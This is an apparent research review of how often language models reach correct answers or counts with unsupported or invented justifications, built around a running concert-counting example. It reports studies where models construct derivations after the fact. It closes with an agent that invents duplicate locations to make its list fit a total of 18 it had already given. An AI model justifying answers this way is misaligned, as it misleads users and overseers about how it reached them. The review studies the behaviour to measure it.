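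### The right number in the wrong role

A citation can point to a passage where the right number means something else. Such passages are common in financial reports, because the same figure often recurs under different years and headings. Xu and colleagues used these reports to test whether a source-aware grader checks what a cited number means or only matches its value.

In one test of ordinary model output, GPT-4.1-mini answered 96 questions about financial reports twice each. For each answer, it gave the two numbers it used, their locations in the report and the operation. Of the 170 calculations that gave the right result, 27 (about 16%) cited evidence that didn't support the numbers in the roles the question required. In all 27, the correct evidence was elsewhere in the same excerpt, so these were faulty citations rather than invented facts. A strict program that compared the quotations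 with the cited locations caught all 27, but it also rejected 33 responses whose citations were valid.

The researchers then tested Jev, a model that estimates the probability that the cited evidence supports a calculation. They accepted a response if the estimate was at least 0.8. Jev rejected all 27 faulty cases and accepted 142 responses that were both right and supported. A simple rule that checked only whether each number appeared at its cited location did almost as well, accepting 141 such responses. Matching numbers could therefore account for nearly all of Jev's performance on these responses.

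To separate answering correctly from justifying faithfully, the researchers kept the question, the numbers and the arithmetic the same and moved one citation to another cell containing the same number. For example, one question asked for Intel's cumulative return relative to a technology index in 2010. The index value was 191 in both 2010 and 2011, so they moved the citation to the 2011 cell, a change that number matching can't detect. Other swaps were harmless controls, in which the new cell gave the same fact under a different heading.

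Jev still accepted four of the six citations that clearly had the wrong role, assigning some of them a probability near 0.95. It also rejected two of the six harmless ones. The researchers classed three other swaps as unclear and kept them separate.

They then tried repeating the column heading next to each citation. With the headings, Jev rejected all four wrong-role citations in this test, which it had previously accepted. But its average estimate for both harmless swaps fell to 0.785, just below the cutoff. The headings made it more sensitive to differences in general, including ones that didn't matter.

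A follow-up on 36 new pages gave a similar result. A reviewer who was not an author and hadn't seen Jev's output decided which citations were valid. In 15 of the 36 pairs, the original citation was valid and the altered one wasn't. Without the headings, Jev accepted two of those 15 altered citations and rejected 25 of the 53 valid citations. With the headings, it accepted none of the 15 and rejected 24 of the 53. These small, constructed tests of one grader show that this kind of failure exists, but not how common it is. Each case had one reviewer, and the follow-up reviewer's labels differed from the researchers' earlier ones on 8 of the 36 pairs.

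The same problem exists in conversations, where small numbers recur often. To support "four concerts", a model might cite a message in which the user bought four tickets to one show. It might also cite a message in which the user was only thinking about going to a concert in October as evidence that they went. In both cases, a program would find the quotation where the model said it was. A researcher could print the session date and the speaker's name next to each cited turn, which is probably the closest equivalent to a column heading. Before anyone relies on a source-aware grader for counting questions, researchers should test it on both kinds of swap: real quotations that don't support the item, and different quotations that do.

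Grader errors matter because they feed directly into the final rate. On the ordinary responses, Jev caught 36 of 37 unsupported citations and wrongly rejected 8 of 153 valid ones. A grader with those error rates would report an unsupported-when-correct rate of about 28% for the 200-question table, close to the true 25%. With the error rates from the follow-up without headings, where it caught 13 of 15 and wrongly rejected 25 of 53, it would report about 57%. If a study knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

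true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The correction matters most when fabrication is rare. If 2% of correct answers contain an unsupported claim, a grader that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will give a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true figure. The two error rates must also be measured on responses like the ones in the study, since Jev's false alarm rate was about 5% on ordinary responses and 47% on constructed ones.

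## How often do correct answers come with unsupported reasons?

None of the studies below measures how often a model given the whole conversation gets the count right but supports it with invented items. The closest work uses full histories, but Sethu and colleagues audited only wrong answers, and LongMemEval does not give its graders the conversation.

Any estimate has to come from related tasks, where the published figures imply rates from 4% to 96%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as a failure and which denominator they used. For example, an answer that cites three of four real concerts fails some of these tests and passes others.

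### Conversations read through a memory system

The closest evidence comes from the LoCoMo conversations. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory system called QEMem and audits its answers and those of three other systems. All four search a stored version of the conversation and pass the results to Claude Opus 4.5, so the model never receives the full history. But the researchers checked everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, against the original conversation, as a study of counting would need to do.

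The researchers drew 240 of the benchmark's 1,540 questions, with a mix of question types and of right and wrong answers, and weighted the results to estimate rates for the whole set. For each question, they collected the messages that LoCoMo's annotators had marked as evidence, the surrounding messages and further passages from a keyword search. A separate Opus 4.5 judge then labelled each factual claim as supported, unsupported, contradicted or unverifiable. The judge had no information about which system had produced the answer, the expected answer or whether the answer had passed. If a claim seemed unsupported, the researchers searched the conversation again before the judge gave a final label.

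| System | Correct | Correct and fully supported | Correct answers without full support | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEMORI | 80.7% | 55.4% | 29.9% | 4.90 |
| MemR³ | 83.8% | 58.9% | 26.4% | 5.75 |
| QEMem | 91.4% | 73.2% | 19.6% | 2.73 |
| SimpleMem | 81.2% | 73.6% | 10.0% | 2.38 |

The first column of figures covers all 1,540 questions and the others are estimates from the subset of 240, so the columns don't multiply out exactly. The unsupported-when-correct rate, in the fourth column, ranges from 10% to 30%. The systems also rank differently by joint score than by accuracy. QEMem is ten points more accurate than SimpleMem, but their joint scores are almost the same.

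The systems differ mostly because NEMORI and MemR³ make more claims per answer. The share of individual claims with support is similar for all four, between 89.6% and 93.3%. If claims fail independently, those shares and the average number of claims predict that 64% of NEMORI's answers, right or wrong, would be fully supported (the audit found 62%), along with 64% of MemR³'s (66%), 74% of QEMem's (78%) and 85% of SimpleMem's (82%).

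This is a problem for counting questions because a list contains many claims. An answer that gives four concerts and their dates contains at least eight claims. At the audit's claim-level rates, only 42% to 57% of such answers would be fully supported. This estimate is an extrapolation from retrieval systems. It also combines right and wrong answers, so correct counts should be fully supported somewhat more often. The researchers report accuracy for 235 questions that ask for a list or a count across several sessions (57.4% to 83.0% with Opus 4.5), but no support rate.

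Most of the unsupported claims were probably wrong details about real events. Li and colleagues also examined the notes that QEMem has the model write before it answers. Each note makes one claim, quotes a passage and names its source. Opus 4.5 wrote 10,213 notes and copied the quotation exactly in 95.9% of them. But in a sample of 144, the cited source fully supported the claim in only 66% and partly supported it in another 33%. Often the model had the central fact right but had added a date or credited something to a person without grounds. Only two claims in the sample had no support or contradicted the source.

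The notes often got relative dates wrong. When the speaker had said "yesterday" or "last night", the date in the note matched the calendar in 176 of 218 cases. For "last year", it matched in 49 of 65. Yadav saw the same kind of error in his LoCoMo answers. If counting questions follow this pattern, real events with made-up dates should be much more common than made-up events.

A single model wrote the answers and judged them all. When the researchers reordered the evidence for 40 answers, the label changed for five. They read 29 disputed cases and found the judge wrong in nine. False alarms inflate low rates the most, so SimpleMem's 10% is the least reliable of the four figures. A smaller check with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68 questions gave joint scores from 44.2% to 74.0%.

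### Real chats, and a gap that is easy to misread

*Where Did the Evidence Go?* (Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko, 2026) uses REALTALK, a benchmark of ten 21-day conversations between real people, with 108 questions that require several separate messages to answer. In the baseline system, a search picks ten messages, and gpt-oss-120b answers from those and cites the ones it relied on. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, accepted 61.1% of the answers, but only 31.5% met the paper's citation test.

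Of the 66 accepted responses, 35 were correct answers and 31 were refusals that the judge considered appropriate. Refusals can never pass the citation test, so we can't conclude from these figures that about half of the accepted answers lacked proper grounds. The judge also recorded nine inappropriate refusals. That leaves 68 attempted answers, of which 34 passed the citation test.

Even that doesn't show how often correct answers were unsupported, because the published totals don't show how many of the 34 answers with proper citations were among the 35 correct ones. The rate could be anywhere from 3% (one of 35), if all 34 were correct, to 97% (34 of 35), if only one was.

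The citation test also doesn't check the justification itself. An answer passes if all of its citations point to messages the model received and at least one cited message is on the annotators' list. An answer that needed three messages can therefore pass by citing one, whatever it says about that message. When a model's citations were invalid, a program replaced them with messages that shared words with the answer, so the model didn't choose all of the citations.

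The most useful result for the full-history setting comes from the 38 of 108 questions for which an improved search gave the model every annotated message. The judge gave full or partial credit to 34 of those responses but found only 28 supported by the messages. For the other 70 questions, 50 responses got credit and 35 had support. Responses were clearly better supported when the model had all the evidence, but at least six of the 38 earned credit without support. A few of those may be refusals, and 38 is a small number, but missing evidence doesn't seem to fully explain the unsupported answers.

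### News articles in full view

In one test from *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) removed the search step and gave each model every news article needed for a question, mixed with 20 irrelevant ones, for a total of about 58,000 tokens. The questions come from the MultiHop-RAG benchmark, and each depends on two to four facts from different articles. The model had to return an answer and the numbers of all the lines it relied on.

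| Model | Questions | Right answer | Every evidence line cited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 86% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88.5% | 35% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 54% | 3% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 48.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5 answered 43 of 50 questions correctly but cited all of the evidence for only 14 of them, so 29 of its correct answers (67%) had incomplete citations. The same was true of 37 of Sonnet 4.5's 41 correct answers and 25 of Gemini 3 Flash's 39. With only 50 questions, the joint scores, which count answers that are both correct and fully cited, are imprecise. GPT-5's joint score is 28%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 42%.

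These rates are the highest in any of the studies, but they show almost nothing about how often models fabricate justifications. An answer fails if it omits any line the annotators marked, and extra lines carry no penalty, so the score measures whether recall is complete and ignores precision. In the concert example, a model that cited the jazz trio, the folk festival and the stadium show but not the string quartet would fail, although everything it cited was real and relevant. A model that cited all four concerts plus an irrelevant line about a symphony would pass.

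News stories also repeat each other, so a model can cite a line that states the right fact but isn't the one the annotators chose. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that real questions may have more than one valid set of evidence.

Part of the difference between models may reflect which facts they tend to cite. In another test, the researchers planted two facts in a long book text, for example that a character is vegan and that brandade is a fish dish, and asked which character can't eat brandade. GPT-5 cited the fact about the character in 95.1% of cases and the fact about the food in 98.6%. Sonnet 4.5 cited them in 64.6% and 21.4%. A model that learned what brandade contains during training can answer without the second fact, so Sonnet 4.5's 8% on the news questions may partly reflect a tendency to leave out facts it didn't need from the text. This explanation fits GPT-5 and Gemini 3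 Flash less well, because both cited nearly everything in the book test but gave complete citations for only 36% and 40% of the news questions.

In the study, giving models more text seems to improve their answers but worsen their citations, which looks worrying for long histories. When a search supplied the text instead, and the number of passages increased from 4 to 200, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58% to 76% while its joint score fell from 34% to 22%. The other two proprietary models showed the same pattern.

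But the comparison is probably biased against longer inputs. With four passages, the search found all the needed facts for only 14% of questions, yet GPT-5 got credit for complete citation on 38%. The scoring must have skipped facts that the search missed, which makes complete citation easier when there is less text.

### Labels for every reasoning step

GRACE, the benchmark that separates context-faithful from process-faithful reasoning, is a better source on fabricated reasoning because it labels every step. Pham and colleagues collected about 160,000 step-by-step answers from ten models: eight open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from four existing datasets, two that require linking facts across Wikipedia passages and two from logic exams. The input always included the relevant text. The researchers excluded tasks with complex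 arithmetic, so counting is at most a small part of the material.

Three language models first judged whether each step was faithful, and they agreed unanimously on 79.2% of the steps. For the test set, the researchers picked answers on which the models disagreed, because those are the hard ones. The set contains 437 answers with 2,044 steps. Two people labelled each answer independently, and a fifth annotator settled their disagreements after talking to both. The two people's agreement on faithfulness was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

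Of the answers with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct conclusion. The figure was 51.6% for the Wikipedia questions and 47.3% for the logic ones.

This figure is a share of the answers with a fault, so it doesn't mean that half of the correct answers contained an unfaithful step. The unsupported-when-correct rate is instead a share of the correct answers. In the made-up table of 200 responses, 70 contained an unsupported claim, and 40 of those were correct. Those 40 are 57% of the responses with an unsupported claim but only 25% of the 160 correct answers. To convert one rate to the other, a reader also needs to know how many correct answers had no fault.

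The test set contains only disputed answers, so it leaves out those that all three judges found clean and those that all three found plainly wrong. Annotators marked 44% to 49% of the steps in the Wikipedia answers and about 30% of the steps in the logic answers as unfaithful. These rates shouldn't be taken as typical because they describe hard cases.

GRACE shows that checking only the conclusions is a poor way to find bad justifications, since it would have missed about half of the faulty answers in this set. In the Wikipedia answers, 46.2% of the errors were claims that no passage supports, a category that covers fabrication, outside knowledge and inferences that go beyond the evidence.

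How often a count with a fabricated justification is still correct probably depends on what the model invents. When a model is counting concerts, for example, inventing a concert usually changes the total, but inventing a date for a real concert doesn't.

### Reasoning with part of the working discarded

The remaining studies are farther from conversations, but two of them include recent models and all of them have a usable denominator.

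A language model stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes in a KV cache. The cache takes up a lot of memory on long inputs, so developers have ways to compress it, usually by discarding the results for some tokens. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) tested whether a model can still justify its answers after compression. They let Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, reason through each question normally. Then they compressed the part of the cache that held the reasoning, and the model wrote its final response from what was left.

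A judge model marked whether each answer was correct and whether the reasoning in the response was fully correct. On 400 responses, a human auditor agreed with it 94.6% of the time. SnapKV, one of the ten token-discarding methods in the study, chooses what to keep by how much attention the model pays to each token. It produced these results:

| Task | Accuracy, full cache | Correct answers with faulty reasoning, full cache | Accuracy, SnapKV | Correct answers with faulty reasoning, SnapKV |
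|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 67.4% | 4.3% | 50.0% | 65.5% |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 57.7% | 42.3% | 56.7% | 76.9% |
| MedCalc (clinical calculations) | 43.8% | 6.2% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| RULER (facts scattered in long text) | 78.9% | 13.4% | 59.5% | 29.0% |

On GPQA, accuracy fell by one point while the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose by 35 points. In 94% of 89 SnapKV responses on AIME with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, the model had reached the right answer and put together an unsupported derivation around it. With the full cache, this happened in 58% of 36 such responses.

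RULER is the task most like counting over a history, because its questions combine facts scattered through 32,000 tokens. Ai and colleagues contrast it with the other tasks because the damage shows up in its accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 27.7% and 61.2% across the ten methods that discard tokens, but the faulty share of the remaining correct answers also rose, to between 24.0% and 82.1%.

The full-cache columns are more useful here because the compression was deliberately harsh and kept only 256 tokens. With the full cache, the model had the whole text and its complete working, but about one in seven of its correct answers on RULER still had faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning includes bad logic and missing steps as well as invented facts, so the rate of invention is lower.

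The full-cache results also suggest that correct answers more often come with faulty reasoning when they are easier to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are hard to guess, and only 4.3% of the correct ones had faulty reasoning. On GPQA, where the model chooses from a few options, the figure was 42.3%. Many counting questions about conversations have an answer between 2 and 5, so they are closer to multiple choice than to AIME in how easy they are to guess. These results come from one small model, and the tasks differ in many other ways, but they are a reason not to expect a rate as low as AIME's for counts.

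### Mathematics and scientific figures

Researchers who test language models on mathematics call a correct answer with unsound working a false positive. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) define the false-positive rate as the share of answers marked correct that have flawed working, so it has the same denominator as the unsupported-when-correct rate. They had people read the solutions step by step because the models they tried as judges, including GPT-4o, were poor at finding flaws. The models they tested are long out of date.

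Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested stronger models on 32 questions that a small model had attempted 32 times each. To provoke the problem, they chose only questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once but never with sound working. They found false positives, meaning correct answers with unsound working, in 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The denominators are evidently the number of questions each model got right.

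These rates, from 14% to 48%, apply to questions that encourage bad shortcuts, and ordinary questions should produce lower rates. The samples are also very small, so the 95% interval for GPT-5 is wide, from about 5% to 31%.

Only some of the flaws have a parallel in counting. Mang and colleagues classified 131 flaws in the small model's correct solutions. The largest group, with 34, consisted of steps that skipped a necessary check, such as dividing by x without making sure that x isn't zero. These steps are careless, but they aren't made up. Another 22 flaws were numerical coincidences. In their example, a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The method is invalid but happens to give the right number, much as a count of a composer's works can be correct if the model invents a symphony and forgets a string quartet. In 21 cases, the correct result appeared after steps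 that didn't lead to it.

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CrossPanel*, asked 15 models multiple-choice questions about scientific figures and requested a brief explanation with each answer. A typical question requires a model to identify a material in one panel and read its measurement in another. For 251 questions, GPT-6 Astra judged whether each explanation named the right object, applied the right experimental conditions, connected the panels properly and read the value correctly.

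Among correct answers, the share with an explicit factual error ranged from 8.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 56.6% for Molmo2-8B. The share was 10.6% for GPT-5.4 mini, 18.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 24.8% for GPT-4o. In one case, a model chose the right option but reported a change of about −10 percentage points when the figure showed −6.

The study separates false statements from missing ones, which the MultiHop-RAG score can't do. Of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 190 correct answers, 16 contained an explicit error, and eight more left a necessary fact out or unresolved. Omissions probably make up a much larger share of the failures on the news questions than in this study, because the news score requires every annotated line.

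Models that answered more questions correctly tended to make fewer errors in the answers they got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest accuracy of the 15 on these questions, at 75.7%, and the lowest error share. Molmo2-8B had the highest error share and an accuracy of 45.0%, close to the bottom. This makes sense if weaker models get more of their correct answers by luck, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. It suggests that, for conversation counts, the rate of unsupported reasons among correct answers should fall as models improve on a given set of questions and rise when the questions get harder.

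### The rates side by side

The table below gives the denominator for each rate. Only the rates calculated over correct answers are comparable with the unsupported-when-correct rate, and even their definitions of failure differ.

| Study | What the model had | Divided by | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Retrieved parts of a conversation | Correct answers | Answers without full support | 10–30% |
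| Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko | Ten retrieved messages | Attempted answers, right or wrong | Answers that fail the citation test | 50% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | All needed articles plus 20 others | Correct answers | Answers with an evidence line uncited | 64–96% |
| Pham and colleagues | All needed passages | Disputed answers with an unfaithful step | Answers that are still correct | 49.5% |
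| Ai and colleagues, RULER with full cache | 32,000 tokens of text | Correct answers | Answers with faulty reasoning | 13% |
| Mang and colleagues | A mathematics problem chosen to provoke errors | Correct answers | Answers with unsound working | 14–48% |
| Lu and colleagues | A scientific figure | Correct answers | Explanations with an explicit factual error | 8–57% |

LoCoMo's 10% to 30% is probably the best starting estimate of how often correct counts over a full history come with unsupported claims of any kind. The rate would be higher for longer lists and should be lower when the evidence is complete. Correct counts that rest on an invented item are probably much rarer, at least for short lists, because most of the errors in the LoCoMo material concern dates and attributions.

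The evidence is also limited by which models were tested. Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the three open-weight models on questions that combine evidence from several long documents. They tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 only on questions about a single research paper placed among ten others. For conversations, the LoCoMo audit covers Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both working from retrieved material. Sethu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash entire spoken histories but didn't measure how well it justified its correct answers. These studies used GPT-6 Astra only to judge the scientific figures.

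## Why does a model that can see the whole history invent details?

When the model is given the full history, an invented symphony must result from what the model does with the text, not from a failed search.

To answer a counting question, a model must receive the relevant events, which Yang and colleagues call access, and then select them and combine them into a number, which they call aggregation. Giving the model the full history provides access, but the model must still aggregate.

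### The same history with more to count

To test aggregation separately, Yang and colleagues used logs of an AI agent acting in a simulated home. They asked how many times the agent had gone somewhere, up to a quarter of the way through the log, up to halfway, or up to the end. The model read the same log each time, so only the number of events to count changed. In 20 of the logs, the model could see every relevant event at all three cut-offs:

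| Average number of events to count | Qwen3-32B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 95% |
| 27 | 85% | 100% |
| 53 | 80% | 90% |

Each log accounts for five percentage points here, so Qwen3-32B went from 20 right answers to 16. If a changed answer were as likely to improve as to get worse, all four would change in the same direction about one time in eight. The drop is suggestive at best, and so is the smaller decline in Qwen3-8B.

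Accuracy drops much more in a larger set of questions. With complete histories in view, Qwen3-32B answered 90 of 114 questions correctly (79%) when the answer combined up to 15 events, but only 28 of 87 (32%) when it combined more. This comparison is less controlled, because the two groups contain different questions and the event counts come from queries that a model wrote. Some questions also ask for several counts at once, which gives the model more to track and more chances to make a mistake.

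The 150-step log that Qwen3-32B miscounted is one of those questions. Two other models read the same complete log, and they made different mistakes:

| Action | True count | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | 77 | 70 | 63 | 64 |
| look | 49 | 47 | 49 | 24 |
| open | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| close | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| examine | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| help | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| take | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
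| move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Sum** | **150** | **139** | **134** | **109** |

Qwen3-32B got three of the eight counts right, gpt-oss-120b got five and Qwen3-235B got one. Every step belongs to exactly one type, so the counts should add up to 150, but all three models' totals are lower. Qwen3-235B, too, made both kinds of error in a single answer, overcounting "take" and "move" by one each and missing 25 "look" actions.

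Telling a model to list the relevant steps before counting helps only somewhat. On 37 questions that combined more than 100 events, this instruction raised accuracy from 10.8% to 18.9% for gpt-oss-120b and from 0% to 24.3% for Qwen3-235B, but left Qwen3-32B at 2.7%. The models read only a selection from the log in this test, so missing evidence probably caused some of the failures.

### Evidence that a model has but doesn't use

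Conversations show a similar gap between having evidence and using it. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tests models on the same facts as conversation histories from the HaluMem benchmark grow. For example, a question might ask for a user's current job, their job at an earlier point, or how their job has changed. Questions about change are the closest to counting because the model has to combine several mentions.

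Three of the systems in the study were models that read the whole conversation up to that point. This is how often they were right at the first two of eight checkpoints and at the last two:

| Model | Current state, early | Current state, late | Change over time, early | Change over time, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.0% | 39.7% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68.8% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 6.7% |
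| GPT-5-nano | 67.8% | 34.8% | 38.4% | 6.5% |

The researchers then checked whether a simple search program could find the session containing the evidence for each of 300 questions. It found the session for 279 of them, including 220 of the 241 that the original system had failed to answer.

The search result matters less for models that already have the whole conversation, but they still got most of those 279 questions wrong. Gemini 3 Flash missed 224, GPT-5-nano 225 and Qwen3.5-35B 232. When Long and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini just the relevant evidence for the questions each model had missed, it answered 80% to 82% correctly. So a small, older model could answer most of the missed questions once everything else was removed.

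This result makes it unlikely that a lack of information caused most of the errors, but it doesn't identify which step went wrong. A model that is given the evidence doesn't have to find the right remarks, interpret them or ignore the rest, and any of these could be the hard part. The questions were also about facts and changes, not totals.

A model that fails to use evidence doesn't have to invent details, since it could say that it can't find the answer. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya separate these outcomes on LongMemEval, using a taxonomy of four kinds of error (commission, omission, distortion and confabulation). "Omission" here means that the model openly signals that it failed to retrieve the information, which is different from silently leaving a concert off a list. Confabulation occurs even when the correct answer is in the text the model received.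 Three annotators labelled all 500 questions and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa = 0.91).

They conclude that better search could fix omissions but not confabulation. Their system, which used retrieval with Qwen3-32B, answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, so its mix of errors is probably a poor guide to those of a strong model with a full history. The distinction is still useful, because overlooking the string quartet doesn't explain why a model adds a symphony when it could answer "I found three, but there may be others".

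### Longer inputs and invented answers

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) uses a benchmark called RIKER to measure combining information and inventing details separately. A program fills a database with made-up facts, then generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it, so the answer key comes from the database. Some questions need only one document, while others, such as "How many leases does Lessor X have?", require the model to combine several.

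As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on single-document questions hardly changed (85.2% to 83.5%), but its accuracy on questions that combine documents fell from 95.5% to 55.5%. Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.8% on single-document questions and from 92.6% to 59.6% on questions that combine documents. The larger collections also held more leases (60 instead of 10), so the models probably had more to combine as well as more to read. The log experiment avoids this problem because the text stays the same.

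RIKER also includes questions that its documents can't answer, so any specific answer is made up. Some ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents. Others ask for a detail that a document in the set lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. This second kind closely resembles the case of the folk festival's made-up date, but the published fabrication rates combine both kinds.

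A larger follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), tested 35 open-weight models. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more than they had at 32,000, but the size of the increase varied enormously:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
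|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

These are the lowest rates that each model achieved at any temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is.

Seven models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Over the same range, Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy fell by ten points. A model that answered "unknown" more often would show this pattern, so a lower fabrication rate doesn't necessarily mean better reading. In Roig's original study, Qwen3-Next-80B's fabrication rate was 40.9% at the shortest length, then 9.6% and 15.2% at longer ones. Roig suspected that the first figure was unreliable because the shortest test had so few of these questions, and the follow-up's 7.0% for the same model supports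 this.

Both studies found that a model can be good at finding real facts and still often invent false ones. In the follow-up, GLM 4.5 Air answered about 91% of the single-document questions correctly and had a fabrication rate of 3.4%, while Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90% correctly and had a fabrication rate of 49.5%. These rates don't transfer directly to counting questions, which usually have some real items to list, and stronger models have since replaced most of the ones tested. Still, the results suggest that training a model to find more of the real concerts wouldn't necessarily stop it from inventing others.

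### Three explanations for a right number with invented support

Trouble with aggregation explains why counts go wrong. A right count with invented support needs something more, and there are at least three candidates.

The errors may cancel by chance. If so, the model counts from a list, written or internal, and independently misses the string quartet and adds the symphony. Correct counts with false lists would then be the cases where the errors happened to balance, among a larger number of false lists, and wrong counts should come with invented items too. The number of items the model adds should also be unrelated to the number it misses. In the earlier calculation, which assumed independent errors, an answer that missed exactly one concert had a 30% chance of containing exactly one false one.

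Alternatively, the model may choose the number first. It might take "four" from a remark by the user, from a rough internal tally, or from a tendency to give typical answers. It then writes a list with four entries, because three would contradict the number it has given. If so, the list should nearly always have the stated length, and inventions should appear when the model runs out of real items. When the count is right but the list omits one real concert, the list should almost always contain one false concert. False concerts should also appear with wrong counts if the list has the stated length. If the model isn't sorting the list by date, the false entry should tend to come near the end.

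The model may also find the right events but fill in missing details with plausible ones. For example, it might count four real concerts, then supply a date, venue or companion that the user never mentioned. The count is correct because the model identified the right events, not by coincidence. The false details should be typical, such as a Saturday date for a festival, and should be more common when the requested format requires details that the history doesn't contain.

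Reconstruction has the most direct support in conversation data, such as the made-up dates Yadav found in LoCoMo answers. But it can't explain a symphony that corresponds to nothing in the history. Mistaken identity, in which the model turns the October string quartet into a November symphony, falls between reconstruction and filling a list to fit the count. Like list-filling, it produces one false item for each missed one, but the false item should resemble the missed one.

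These explanations can also apply at the same time. For example, a model could take its number from a remark, find three concerts, invent a fourth, and get the date of the folk festival wrong.

### Tests that would tell them apart

A single answer can fit several of these accounts, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to change the history or the question and see how the answer changes. The table below gives the predictions for the answer that names the symphony and omits the string quartet, except in the last column, which covers an answer that lists all four real concerts with some false details.

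| Change | If errors cancel | If the number comes first | If only the details are reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the jazz trio, which the model listed | The number falls to three and the entry disappears | The number stays at four and another invention fills the gap, unless the number came from an internal tally | The number falls to three and the entry disappears |
| Delete the string quartet, which the model missed | The answer stays at "four", symphony included, and is now wrong | With an internal tally, the number falls to three and the symphony is no longer needed | The number falls to three, because this model had listed the quartet |
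| Insert a wrong total of five | Little change | The number rises to five and the list gains an invented entry | Little change |
| Ask for the list before the number | Inventions are about as common as before | Inventions that make up for omissions become rarer | False details are about as common as before |

Deleting the string quartet, the concert the model left off its list, is the most informative of these changes. If the model never registered the quartet, the count should stay the same. If the count drops, the model must have used the quartet somehow, which would be good evidence for an internal tally that the written list doesn't reflect.

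Deletion is hard to do properly. A researcher has to remove every trace of the concert, including the assistant's replies and any later remark about the hangover. A control version should omit an unrelated passage of the same length, in case shortening the history is enough to change the answer. The original history also needs many repeated runs because the output varies. If a study selects answers that mention an invented symphony, the symphony will often be missing when the same history is run again.

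The source of the wrong total also matters. If the user writes "five concerts was plenty for one year", that is evidence that they went to five, and a model that answers "five" is arguably reading correctly. A cleaner test would attribute the number to someone who couldn't know how many concerts the user attended, or begin the model's answer with "Five" and let the model continue. The second version would show that the model can fill a list to match a number it is given, but not that it does so when no number is supplied.

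Models don't always use a count they are given. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the log with a correct count computed by a program. On the 20 fully visible logs, the model was right only 75% of the time at the highest load, and in each error it had recounted the steps itself instead of using the count provided. Ignoring an inserted total is evidence against the idea that a model copies numbers from remarks, but the model could still be working from an internal tally.

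Changing the order of the list and the number works best with models that answer immediately. Many current models reason at length before the visible answer, so a number at the top of the reply may come from a list in that reasoning that the reader never sees. Researchers would need to read the reasoning or switch it off.

### A list of 20 places and a total of 18

In one published failure, an agent's count did not match the list it gave to explain it. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents play games and then answer questions about what had happened. It asked one agent how many different locations it had visited in a text adventure. The agent answered 18, but the correct answer was 25. In its explanation, the agent named 20 locations and said that removing duplicates left 18.

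All 20 locations in the model's list match the game's record, and five others are missing. The model invented the duplicates. It cited "Ice" and "Ice Room", and "Fresco" and "Fresco Room", as examples, but its list contained each room only once. An honest count of that list would have given 20.

The prompt asked for the answer first and the explanation second, which may help explain what happened. If the agent kept to that order, it had given 18 as its answer before it named any locations. It then listed two locations too many and claimed a correction that brought the total back to 18. The agent seems to have written the explanation to fit the number, although it did so with a false step rather than a false item.

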